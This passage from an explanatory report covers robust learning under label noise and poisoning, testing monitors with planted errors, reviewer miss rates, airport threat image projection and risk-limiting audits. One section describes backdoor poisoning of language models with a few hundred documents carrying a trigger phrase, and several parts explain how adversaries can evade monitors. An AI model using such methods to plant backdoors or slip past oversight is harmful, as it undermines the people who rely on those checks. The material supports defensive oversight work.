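examples are enough to choose among N candidates with a probability of failure of at most δ, provided that one of the candidates is perfect. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 23,500 examples at a noise rate of 20% and 212,000 at 40%. The overseer doesn't have to know the exact noise rate. An upper bound will do, although a cautious bound calls for more examples.

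The formula does not account for computing time. Diochnos shows that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be impractically hard, even for some simple kinds of rule, though other methods sometimes avoid this problem.

Noisy labels are less reliable for grading one monitor than for ranking several monitors. An observed error of 26% means a true error of 10% if the noise rate is 20%, but nearly 16% if the noise rate is 15%. The labels alone are not enough to determine the noise rate.

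Wrong labels make grading especially misleading when bad items are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 invoices are bad and 1% of the labels flip, about 99 good invoices and 99 bad ones end up labeled "bad", so half of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would flag only half of the invoices labeled "bad", and an overseer who trusted the labels would conclude that it misses 50% of bad invoices.

If some items are harder to label than others, even the ranking of candidates can be wrong. Suppose clerks mislabel 40% of a difficult type that makes up 15% of invoices, and label everything else correctly. One candidate judges every difficult invoice correctly but misjudges some easy ones, which amount to 10% of all invoices. Its true error is 10%, but it disagrees with 16% of the labels. Another candidate gets every difficult invoice wrong and every easy one right. Its true error is 15%, but it disagrees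 with only 9% of the labels, so the department would choose it over the first. A perfect candidate would still rank first, because it would disagree with only 6% of the labels.

### Adversaries who flip labels at random opportunities

Diochnos presents a proof by Sloan that the same number of examples is enough for malicious label noise as for random label noise. If the adversary flips every label it gets the chance to flip, the noise is random, and with enough examples the perfect candidate agrees with more labels than any candidate whose true error is e or more. Each label the adversary leaves correct instead gives the perfect candidate one more agreement and any other candidate at most one more, so the perfect candidate's lead never shrinks.

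The proof requires a perfect candidate, which an overseer can rarely count on. Suppose the best candidate has a true error of 5%, another has 10%, and they never misjudge the same invoice. If an adversary can flip any of a random 30% of labels, it can choose to flip only those that the better candidate gets right and the other gets wrong. The better candidate then has an observed error of 8% and the worse one 7%. Random noise at a 30% rate would give observed errors of 32% and 34%, which ranks the candidates correctly.

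### Adversaries who replace whole examples

An adversary who can replace both the item and its label needs far fewer opportunities than one who can change only the label. Kearns and Li proved this with the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes two different situations produce exactly the same data. Diochnos gives a version that fits the department well.

Suppose 95% of invoices are routine and 5% are a rare type. Two rules agree on the routine invoices, but one labels the rare type good and the other labels it bad. Only one rule is correct. A monitor that gets the rare type wrong has a true error of 5%, so it must learn which rule is correct to get below 5%.

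Whenever the adversary has an opportunity, it replaces the example with an invoice of the rare type and gives it the wrong label. The rare type then appears with the right label with probability (1 − h)e and with the wrong label with probability h. These are equal when

h = e/(1 + e),

which is 4.8% for e = 5%. Of 10,000 examples, about 9,048 are then routine, 476 are of the rare type with the right label and 476 are of the rare type with the wrong one. The data look the same whichever rule is correct, so no method can tell them apart, and more data won't help. If the adversary has more opportunities than this, it can use the extra ones to supply honest examples.

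No learner can therefore guarantee an error below e if malicious noise reaches e/(1 + e). A stricter target tolerates less noise:

| Target error (e) | Malicious noise that makes it unreachable |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |

The first row matters most to the department. Only 1% of its invoices are bad, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has a true error of 1%. To be sure of doing better, the department has to keep malicious examples below about 1% of its training data. This is a worst case, and an adversary may not find a rare type of item that divides the candidates so neatly. But an overseer can't rule out the worst case by looking at the labels.

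### Predictions that leave room for doubt

The proof assumes that the monitor flags either all or none of the invoices of the rare type. If it instead flagged each one with 50% probability, it would misclassify half of them on average, whichever rule was correct, so its true error would be 2.5% rather than 5%.

Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that this improvement is available in general. Under malicious noise at rate h, the lowest error that a learner with definite predictions can guarantee is about h/(1 − h). Randomized predictions can halve this error. Earlier researchers had shown that no learner could reduce it by more than half, but with a reasonable number of examples they had only reduced it to six sevenths. The number of examples Blanc's method needs is proportional to the complexity of the candidate rules. Definite predictions can do about as well if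 no single item makes up a noticeable share of the data.

This also explains why Servedio gives a higher limit for malicious noise, 2e/(1 + 2e), or 9.1% for e = 5%. At that rate, half of h/(1 − h) equals e, so it matches the limit for randomized predictions.

Randomizing helps the overseer because an adversary who has cast doubt on the rare type can't count on getting all of those invoices through. If the adversary needs 20 of them to pass, the monitor will almost certainly flag at least one, as long as it randomizes separately for each invoice. The drawback is that the department must review about 250 of the 500 invoices of that type each month, even if nearly all of them are good.

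### Adversaries who pick the examples

In noise models up to and including malicious noise, an adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples. An adversary who can choose the examples does much more harm by corrupting the same number. Diochnos prefers to call corruption of chosen examples "poisoning" and reserves "noise" for corruption of randomly selected ones.

He gives an example that involves only labels. Suppose a monitor learns one verdict for each supplier, following the majority of that supplier's labels. An adversary picks a few suppliers who together account for 500 of 10,000 invoices, or 5%, and flips just over half of each supplier's labels. That takes slightly more than 250 changes, or 2.5% of all the labels, and the monitor gets every invoice from those suppliers wrong. If the changed labels were chosen at random, only about a dozen would belong to those suppliers, and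 their majorities would not change. In general, changing just over a fraction e/2 of the labels can be enough to raise the error rate to e.

An overseer who knows that 2.5% of the labels are wrong therefore still needs to find out who picked them. The next table shows the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when the adversary controls 5% of the examples, from the formulas in Blanc:

| Adversary | Definite predictions | Randomized predictions |
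|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, if the learner also has a trusted unlabeled sample | 10% | 5% |
| Nasty noise that affects only labels | 10% | 5% |

A trusted unlabeled sample is a random selection of ordinary items that the adversary hasn't touched. It takes little work to collect because nobody has to label the items, and the learner can use it to estimate how common each type of item is.

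In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a method that withstands malicious noise also withstands nasty noise. With unlimited computing time, an exhaustive search keeps the error roughly proportional to h under both kinds of noise. For methods that run in a reasonable time, the answer depends on what the methods assume about the mix of items.

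If a method works for any mix, it can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of about e(1 − h) + h. With e and h both at 5%, that is just under 10%. If a method works only for one known mix, this conversion may not exist. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems that an efficient method can learn despite malicious noise at some rate, but nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or any smaller fraction, would leave every efficient method barely better than a coin toss. The researchers built these problems specially, so invoices are unlikely to behave this way. A broad class of methods ignores contradictory examples, meaning pairs in which the same item has both labels. For these methods, the rates of malicious and nasty noise they can withstand differ by at most a factor of two.

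Engineers often train several monitors and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. The same paper explains that this check can fail if an adversary saw all the data before choosing which examples to corrupt. The held-out examples are then not independent of the monitors, so the best score may be uninformative. Blanc and colleagues found a more delicate procedure that works. An overseer can also avoid the problem by grading monitors on labels the adversary never had access to.

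Another precaution is to collect more examples than necessary and train on a random subset. An adversary who tailored the errors to particular examples then can't know which will remain. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2022) that this removes an adversary's advantage from seeing the data if it can only add examples and the pool is large enough. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends this equivalence between adversaries who see the data and those who don't. But if 5% of the pool is bad, about 5% of the subset will be bad too, and the adversary can still aim all the bad examples at one supplier.

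### When the number of bad examples matters more than the share

All of these results measure the adversary's effort as a share of the data, because they concern a monitor's overall error. But an adversary may want the monitor to fail only in a narrow case, such as when an invoice contains a certain phrase, which hardly affects the overall error.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much bad data it takes to poison a language model. The study, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase.

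One hundred documents were too few to do this reliably at any model size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training, when the number of clean examples varied from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models behaved normally without the phrase, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

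The planted behavior was simple and fairly harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior. The study also didn't test whether the behavior would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, though further training on clean text weakened it in one experiment.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful planted behavior could survive later training on clean data, and that the effect was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. They set the amount of bad data as a share of the total, so their results don't show whether a fixed number of bad examples would be enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can strengthen the effect. An overseer therefore can't rely on diluting bad data with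 clean data. It also isn't safe to approve a suspicious batch because a model trained on that batch alone shows no harmful behavior.

The share of corrupted data still matters for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a known fraction of corrupted data. The models' loss of accuracy in predicting clean text grew roughly in proportion to that fraction raised to a power (a power law), and the exponent depended on the size of the model and the length of training.

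The number of documents needed to plant a behavior plays the same role as b, the smallest harmful number, in an audit. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 bad documents, an overseer has to examine about 1.2% of the collection. For a collection of 100 million, that means examining 1.2 million documents, and the examiners have to be able to recognize a poisoned one. Finding one bad document would leave the other 249 or so in place, so the overseer would also need to trace where it came from.

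### A trusted labeled set

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defenses against poisoned data by when they apply. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favor reliable examples or limit the influence of doubtful ones. After training, they can use a small clean set to detect a poisoned model or correct its behavior.

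An overseer also needs a small clean set for grading. It should be a random sample of real work, labeled by people the adversary can't influence, and nobody who supplies training labels should be able to see or change it. With about 2,000 items, the overseer can measure a true error rate of 5% to within one percentage point. The miss rate is harder to measure because, if 1% of items are bad, the set contains only about 20 of them. A monitor that catches 16 of those 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

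The same trusted people can check the training labels. Suppose they relabel a random 500 of the department's 10,000 invoices and disagree with 25 of the labels. The noise rate is about 5%, which would be harmless if the errors were random. The overseer should also sort the errors by supplier. If an adversary has flipped 250 labels at a few suppliers, about 12 of them will be in the sample, and they will stand out only when sorted this way.

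A trusted set, like any other test, can only reveal failures that its examples trigger. If a monitor fails only on invoices that contain a certain phrase, and the set has no such invoices, the monitor will get a perfect grade.

### Repeated independent labels

An overseer can ask three people to label each item and use the majority's answer. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five people, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

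If errors are random and more invoices are available, the department would learn more by labeling new invoices once than by labeling each invoice three times. At a noise rate of 20%, using three labels per invoice reduces the number of invoices the department needs by about 43%, but increases the total number of labels by about 70%.

Repeated labels are more valuable against an adversary. Suppose one of the department's 20 clerks is dishonest and the others are wrong 5% of the time. With one label per invoice, the dishonest clerk decides the answer for 5% of invoices. With three labels from randomly chosen clerks, the dishonest clerk labels 15% of invoices but has only one of the three votes, so at least one honest clerk must make a mistake on the same invoice for the wrong answer to win. That happens on about 1.5% of all invoices, and the dishonest clerk can't tell in advance which ones.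 Two dishonest clerks working together would have a majority on another 1.6%.

These figures assume that clerks can't choose their invoices or see each other's labels. Random assignment is worthwhile even with one label per invoice, and it costs almost nothing. A dishonest clerk who can choose invoices could take every one from a single supplier and decide what the monitor learns about that supplier. If invoices are assigned at random, the clerk can cause only malicious label noise, which is much easier to withstand.

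Labeling each item several times doesn't help if the labelers share a mistake, as three copies of one AI model often would. Diochnos notes that when a program produces labels for further training, it may be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of item. A majority vote then raises the error rate. If three labelers are each independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

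### Limits on each source

An overseer can also use the formulas to limit how much data it accepts from any one source, such as a clerk, a contractor or a website. If a dishonest source can choose which items to label, its share should stay below e/2, or 2.5% for a target error of 5%. If two sources might work together, the limit for each is 1.25%, so the overseer needs at least 80 sources. The department's 20 clerks each supply 5% of the labels, which is too much if they choose their own invoices. The department can't easily hire 60 more clerks, so random assignment and repeated labels are the better remedy.

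The overseer should also keep every source well below half of the labels in each class that matters, because a source within the overall limit can still dominate one class. For example, a clerk who provides 1% of all labels might provide 100 of the 120 labels for one supplier.

Limiting the share of documents that one source can supply does little against planted behavior. In a collection of 1,000,000 documents, a limit of 1.25% lets one source supply 12,500, which is 50 times the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The overseer also needs to limit the number of documents from each source, but nobody has established a safe limit. Although 100 documents failed to plant one behavior, the same number might be enough to plant another. Both kinds of limit also depend on knowing who is behind each source, because one person on the open internet can easily pose as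 many sources.

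## Testing a monitor or audit with planted errors

The few bad invoices in the department's trusted set are probably mostly honest mistakes, so to find out how often deliberately chosen errors get through, the overseer has to make some, mix them into the ordinary work and count how many go uncaught. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), US regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

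### Planting errors and following them

The overseer first sorts possible errors into classes by how much harm they could do and how closely they resemble honest mistakes. A small invoice submitted twice would belong in one class, and a large invoice for services nobody provided in another. The resemblance matters because an examiner who thinks an error is an honest mistake may correct it without investigating further.

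Someone outside the review team then plants the errors at random times, without telling the reviewers, and keeps a secret list of them. With the list, that person can stop the company from paying any planted invoice that gets through. The overseer also needs the list to subtract planted errors from the monthly count. Otherwise, 25 planted errors would set off the count alarm at 130 in about a third of honest months.

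The overseer should follow each planted error to the final decision. Suppose the monitor flags 95 of 100 planted errors, staff open 76 of those 95, and they recognize 53 of the 76 as bad. A test of the monitor alone would show 95% detection, although staff stop only 53% of the errors. Recording the result of each stage also shows where to improve. The monitor misses 5 errors, while staff leave 19 flagged errors unopened and wrongly approve 23.

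GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that AI companies publish some figures on how often their monitors flag staged misconduct by AI agents, but too little for outsiders to judge the whole process up to human review. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research reported that nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

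### How many errors to plant

If the department plants 300 errors and catches them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%. One miss raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. At 25 planted errors a month, the test takes a year, and the result covers the whole year, even if the monitor or the staff changed halfway through.

The limit applies only to errors like those planted. Three hundred copies of one forged invoice test little more than how the department handles that forgery. If the 300 errors are split evenly among ten classes and the department catches them all, the upper limit on the miss rate in any one class is still 9.5%. The department would have to plant about 3,000 errors to lower that limit to 1% for each class. It would need about 5,300 to be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, which would take more than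 17 years at 25 a month.

The department can save effort by planting most of its errors in the classes where a few errors would do serious harm. If one error is enough, as with a security hole in a code change, even a 5% miss rate may be too high. If serious harm takes 20 errors and the department has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it will miss all 20 less than once in a thousand attempts.

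### Reporting the worst class first

Suppose the department plants 400 errors, each worth the same amount to an adversary, with these results:

| Class of planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services never provided | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Inflated prices | 150 | 148 | 99% |
| Goods never delivered | 80 | 79 | 99% |
| Duplicate invoices | 150 | 149 | 99% |
| All classes | 400 | 380 | 95% |

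An adversary who knows or guesses these rates will invoice for services never provided, and 80% of those invoices will get through. The 95% average depends on how many errors of each class the tester planted. With equal numbers in each class, the average would have been 79%, even with the same detection rate for each class.

Twenty planted errors are too few to measure the weak class's detection rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the average.

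Chance can also make the monitor look weak on one class of errors. If the true detection rate is 95% in all ten classes and the department plants 30 errors in each, at least one class will have a measured rate of 87% or less nearly half the time. The overseer should therefore retest the worst class with new cases before redesigning the monitor around it.

When classes of error differ in harm, the report should rank them by how much an adversary gains on average from each attempt. An error worth 200 dollars that gets through 80% of the time brings 160 dollars on average, while one worth 10,000 dollars that gets through 10% of the time brings 1,000 dollars. The second class should come first, even though the monitor catches a larger share of its errors. An overseer who uses planted errors to compare two monitors should set both to raise the same number of false alarms, as with the harm measure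 for detectors.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a similar gap between classes when they analyzed millions of searches by players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

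### Reviewers who rarely see an error

The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss far more targets in a visual search when targets are rare, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same. In some of them, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

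Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search images when targets are common (in about half of the images) and when they are rare (most often in 2% to 5%). When targets were rare, people set a much higher threshold of evidence for reporting one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other items.

A change of threshold alone can produce a difference this large. Suppose bad items look, on average, 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious than good ones. A reviewer with a threshold halfway between the two averages misses 11% of bad items and wrongly flags 11% of good ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold by 0.75 standard deviations, they miss 31% of bad items and wrongly flag 2% of good ones.

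Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect too, and the analysis found no reliable difference between them and novices. The analysis may overestimate the average effect, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because they lacked the data.

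*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a test of whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimates that the rarity of cancer may account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss. An overseer who tests reviewers in a special session full of bad items will therefore probably overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

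The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

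Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching images. The effect may be different for people reading invoices or code, so the department should measure it in its own reviewers.

### How planted errors change the reviewers

Planting errors makes bad items more common, so it can improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. They then scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 150 ordinary ones and measured detection only in the ordinary ones.

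In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were another. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter, which may explain these results.

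If reviewers respond to invoices in the same way, they will get better at catching the planted classes of error, and the test results will overstate how well they catch other errors. An adversary who learns which errors the overseer plants can avoid them. The overseer should therefore keep the planted classes secret and vary them. It should also keep planting errors, since the improvement may fade if the planting stops.

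Feedback can help or hurt reviewers' ability to find errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people raised their thresholds more when they learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people received feedback only on the planted targets, and it seemed to help them find the less common kind. An overseer could therefore tell reviewers about planted errors they missed without confirming every correct approval, but reviewers would then learn what planted errors look like.

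### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. In *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration describes the method as a way to keep officers attentive, evaluate them and plan their training. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few fictional threats have to retrain.

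Projection may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted it detected more threats than those that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether projection scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. They analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats at a European airport over four years and compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for projected threats.

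Detection was also much weaker in the hardest covert tests. According to the researchers' statistical model, a screener with an average projection score at a typical checkpoint would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests but only 35% of the hardest. For a knife in the hardest tests, the figure is about 21%, assuming that the effects of weapon and difficulty simply combine. An average of 79% could therefore hide a much lower detection rate in the hardest tests.

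Part of the gap between projected and real threats may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag.

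Such flaws seem to matter less than one might expect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to the other items. They estimate that removing these images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. An overseer can run a similar check by asking people who know the work to tell planted errors from real ones. If they can do so reliably, reviewers probably can too.

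Threat image projection tests only the X-ray stage, while a covert test can also cover manual searches. The system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied also didn't measure false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. The department should look at each reviewer's false alarms as well as the planted errors they catch.

The department should also be slow to judge individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the threats weren't too easy. Decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214 per screener. At 25 planted errors a month, the department can measure the whole team's performance but not each reviewer's.

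### Errors that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to planted errors is that they cover only the kinds of error the tester thought of. An adversary may think of a kind the tester overlooked, and successful tests on other kinds, however many there are, can't show how high the miss rate for that kind might be.

Independent testers reduce this problem because they are likely to think of different errors. For AI monitoring, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could check how much activity the monitors cover, how accurately they identify harmful behavior and whether their alarms lead to proper review.

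The overseer can also use two independent teams to estimate roughly how many weak classes remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 weak classes and another finds 10, with 5 on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 12, or about 42%. If its 10 classes are the same share of all weak classes, there are about 24 in total. The teams found 17 between them, which leaves about 7. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious classes first.

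The overseer also has to keep replacing the planted errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a rising share of projected threats over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. They advise replacing more of the easy images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. An overseer can separate the two explanations by planting both old and new cases, because familiarity would improve detection of only the old ones.

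Some classes of errors will remain untested, so the overseer needs a safety margin. If examiners recognize 70% of errors in the weakest class tested, the earlier figure of about 1,990 audits a month applies. If the department assumes they would recognize only 50% in an untested class, it needs about 2,780. The 50% is a judgment, and an adversary might find a class that examiners recognize even less often.

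Lowering the limit for the manager's check to 5,000 dollars would raise b to 40. The audit could then shrink from 2,780 invoices to about 1,440, even with the 50% assumption.

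## Deciding what to do when an error is found

When an audit finds a bad invoice, the department can correct it and carry on, or it can look for more. Financial auditors decide partly by judging whether the error was deliberate. Election auditors have a procedure that doesn't require that judgment.

### Judging whether an error was honest

Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, auditors consider the nature and cause of a misstatement as well as its size. It may come from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or fraud. Fraud ordinarily calls for "a broader consideration of possible implications" than an error does, because a supplier who deliberately adds 500 dollars to one invoice may well have done the same to others, while a clerk who mistypes one amount has probably not mistyped the next.

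Under *AS 2810*, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, auditors can't assume that any error or fraud is an isolated case. If a misstatement might be intentional, and its effect could be material or is hard to determine, they have to gather more evidence. They also have to reconsider the honesty of the people involved and whether several of them may be colluding, which would make their documents less reliable. If a senior manager is involved, even a small misstatement may point to a wider problem.

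Further evidence can come from a different source instead of a larger sample. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn auditors not to respond to a fraud risk merely by examining more items. If a supplier has forged both the invoices and the delivery notes, checking 500 pairs is no better than checking 50, and the department would learn more by asking warehouse staff what arrived.

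### How much one error proves

Suppose that 1% of the department's suppliers are adversaries, and that 90% of adversaries' errors favor the supplier, for example by overcharging. Suppose also that only 10% of honest suppliers' errors favor the supplier, since most are mistakes such as a wrong date. If adversaries and honest suppliers make errors at the same rate, 100 of every 10,000 errors come from adversaries, and 90 of those favor the supplier. Honest suppliers make the other 9,900, and 990 of those favor the supplier. Adversaries therefore make 90 of the 1,080 errors that favor the supplier, or about 8%.

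Each further error of this kind from the same supplier multiplies the odds by nine, which is 90% divided by 10%:

| Self-serving errors found | Odds of adversary to honest supplier | Probability of an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

A reviewer who looks at three errors from the same supplier separately will see an 8% chance of dishonesty each time, and may clear the supplier each time. The department should therefore file its findings by supplier. Auditors do something similar under AS 2810 when they review a company's estimates. Each estimate may be reasonable on its own, but if all of them raise the reported earnings, management may be biased.

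The errors have to be independent. If a supplier copied three wrong prices from one outdated list, the three errors count as one, and the probability that the supplier is an adversary stays at about 8%. The probability also depends on how common adversaries are. If only one supplier in 1,000 is an adversary, three independent self-serving errors raise the probability to 42%.

The main weakness is that an adversary can change these ratios. An error that doesn't favor the supplier divides the odds by nine, so a supplier who overcharges by 5,000 dollars on one invoice can cancel the suspicion by undercharging by 5 dollars on another. The department could adjust its ratios once it noticed this, but the supplier could still match the honest pattern exactly by making nine 5-dollar undercharges for every overcharge, at a cost of 45 dollars. Comparing amounts instead of counts would expose this,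 but the adversary would then look for another way to avoid suspicion.

The 90% figure is also likely to be too high for the adversaries who matter most, those who disguise their errors well. The department can estimate it only from adversaries it has caught, and these are less likely to be caught. The absence of clear signs of intent is therefore a poor reason to stop searching, even though finding such signs is a good reason to search more widely.

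### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials don't have to decide whether an error was deliberate. They draw paper ballots at random and examine them until the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner really won (Lindeman and Stark, 2012, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*). If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the announced result.

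The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the announced result is wrong, whatever the cause. With a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result. The share of all audited results left wrong should be below 5%, because most are right to begin with and the audit can't overturn a correct one. According to *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), the limit has to hold for every possible true tally, so an adversary can't push the chance of a missed error above it by choosing which votes to change.

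Earlier audits aimed only to detect errors. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that this makes sense if the paper and machine records should match perfectly, because a single discrepancy then justifies examining everything. With hand-marked ballots, where a few honest discrepancies are normal, the same rule would often lead to a needless full count.

### The ballot-polling test

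The simplest kind of risk-limiting audit is a ballot-polling audit, which needs only the reported result and the paper ballots. The most popular version, according to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), is a test called BRAVO. Suppose there are two candidates, the announced winner has 55% of the votes and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors then proceed as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and put it back afterward.
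3. Multiply the score by 1.1 (twice 55%) if the vote is for the announced winner, or by 0.9 (twice 45%) if it is for the loser.
4. Stop if the score has reached 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up sampling and count all the ballots by hand.

The table shows the score after a sample that matches the reported result and after one that is evenly split:

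| Ballots drawn | Score if 55% are for the winner | Score if 50% are for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 20.2 | 0.05 |

To see why the auditors can stop at 20, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and always bets a tenth of their money that the next ballot is for the announced winner. The gambler's money matches the score throughout. If the election was a tie, the bets are fair, and the gambler has 1 dollar on average however long they play. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1 dollar. If the announced winner lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

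If the reported result is accurate, the audit examines about 600 ballots on average. This number depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on how many ballots were cast. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives an average of about 2,400 ballots for a margin of 5 percentage points, half the margin in the example. At 1 point, the same formula gives about 60,000.

According to the online calculator *rlacalc*, one audit in ten needs more than twice the average number of ballots, and one in a hundred needs more than four times the average. Officials who want to finish in a single round therefore have to draw far more than 600 ballots.

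The audit can also lead to a full count when the right candidate won by less than reported. In the example, the score tends to fall if the winner's true share is below about 52.5%. Lindeman and Stark reduce this problem by basing the multipliers on a share slightly below the reported one, which makes the average audit a little longer.

If the machines record how they read each ballot, auditors can compare those records with the paper and examine far fewer ballots. With a 10% risk limit and a margin of 10% of the ballots cast, Lindeman and Stark's rule allows the audit to stop after 48 ballots without a discrepancy. If the machine missed a faint vote for the loser on one ballot, the auditors need to examine 14 more. If it gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser, they need to examine 70 more. The number of extra ballots depends on how much the error favors the announced winner, so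 nobody has to decide whether someone made it on purpose.

### Recent statewide audits

Colorado has run risk-limiting audits since 2017 and completed its latest in November 2026. State officials have never found a discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment, according to *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (Focal News, 2026). Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit the same month, under laws passed in 2021. Sixteen other states have similar audits, according to the Texas secretary of state's press release, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026).

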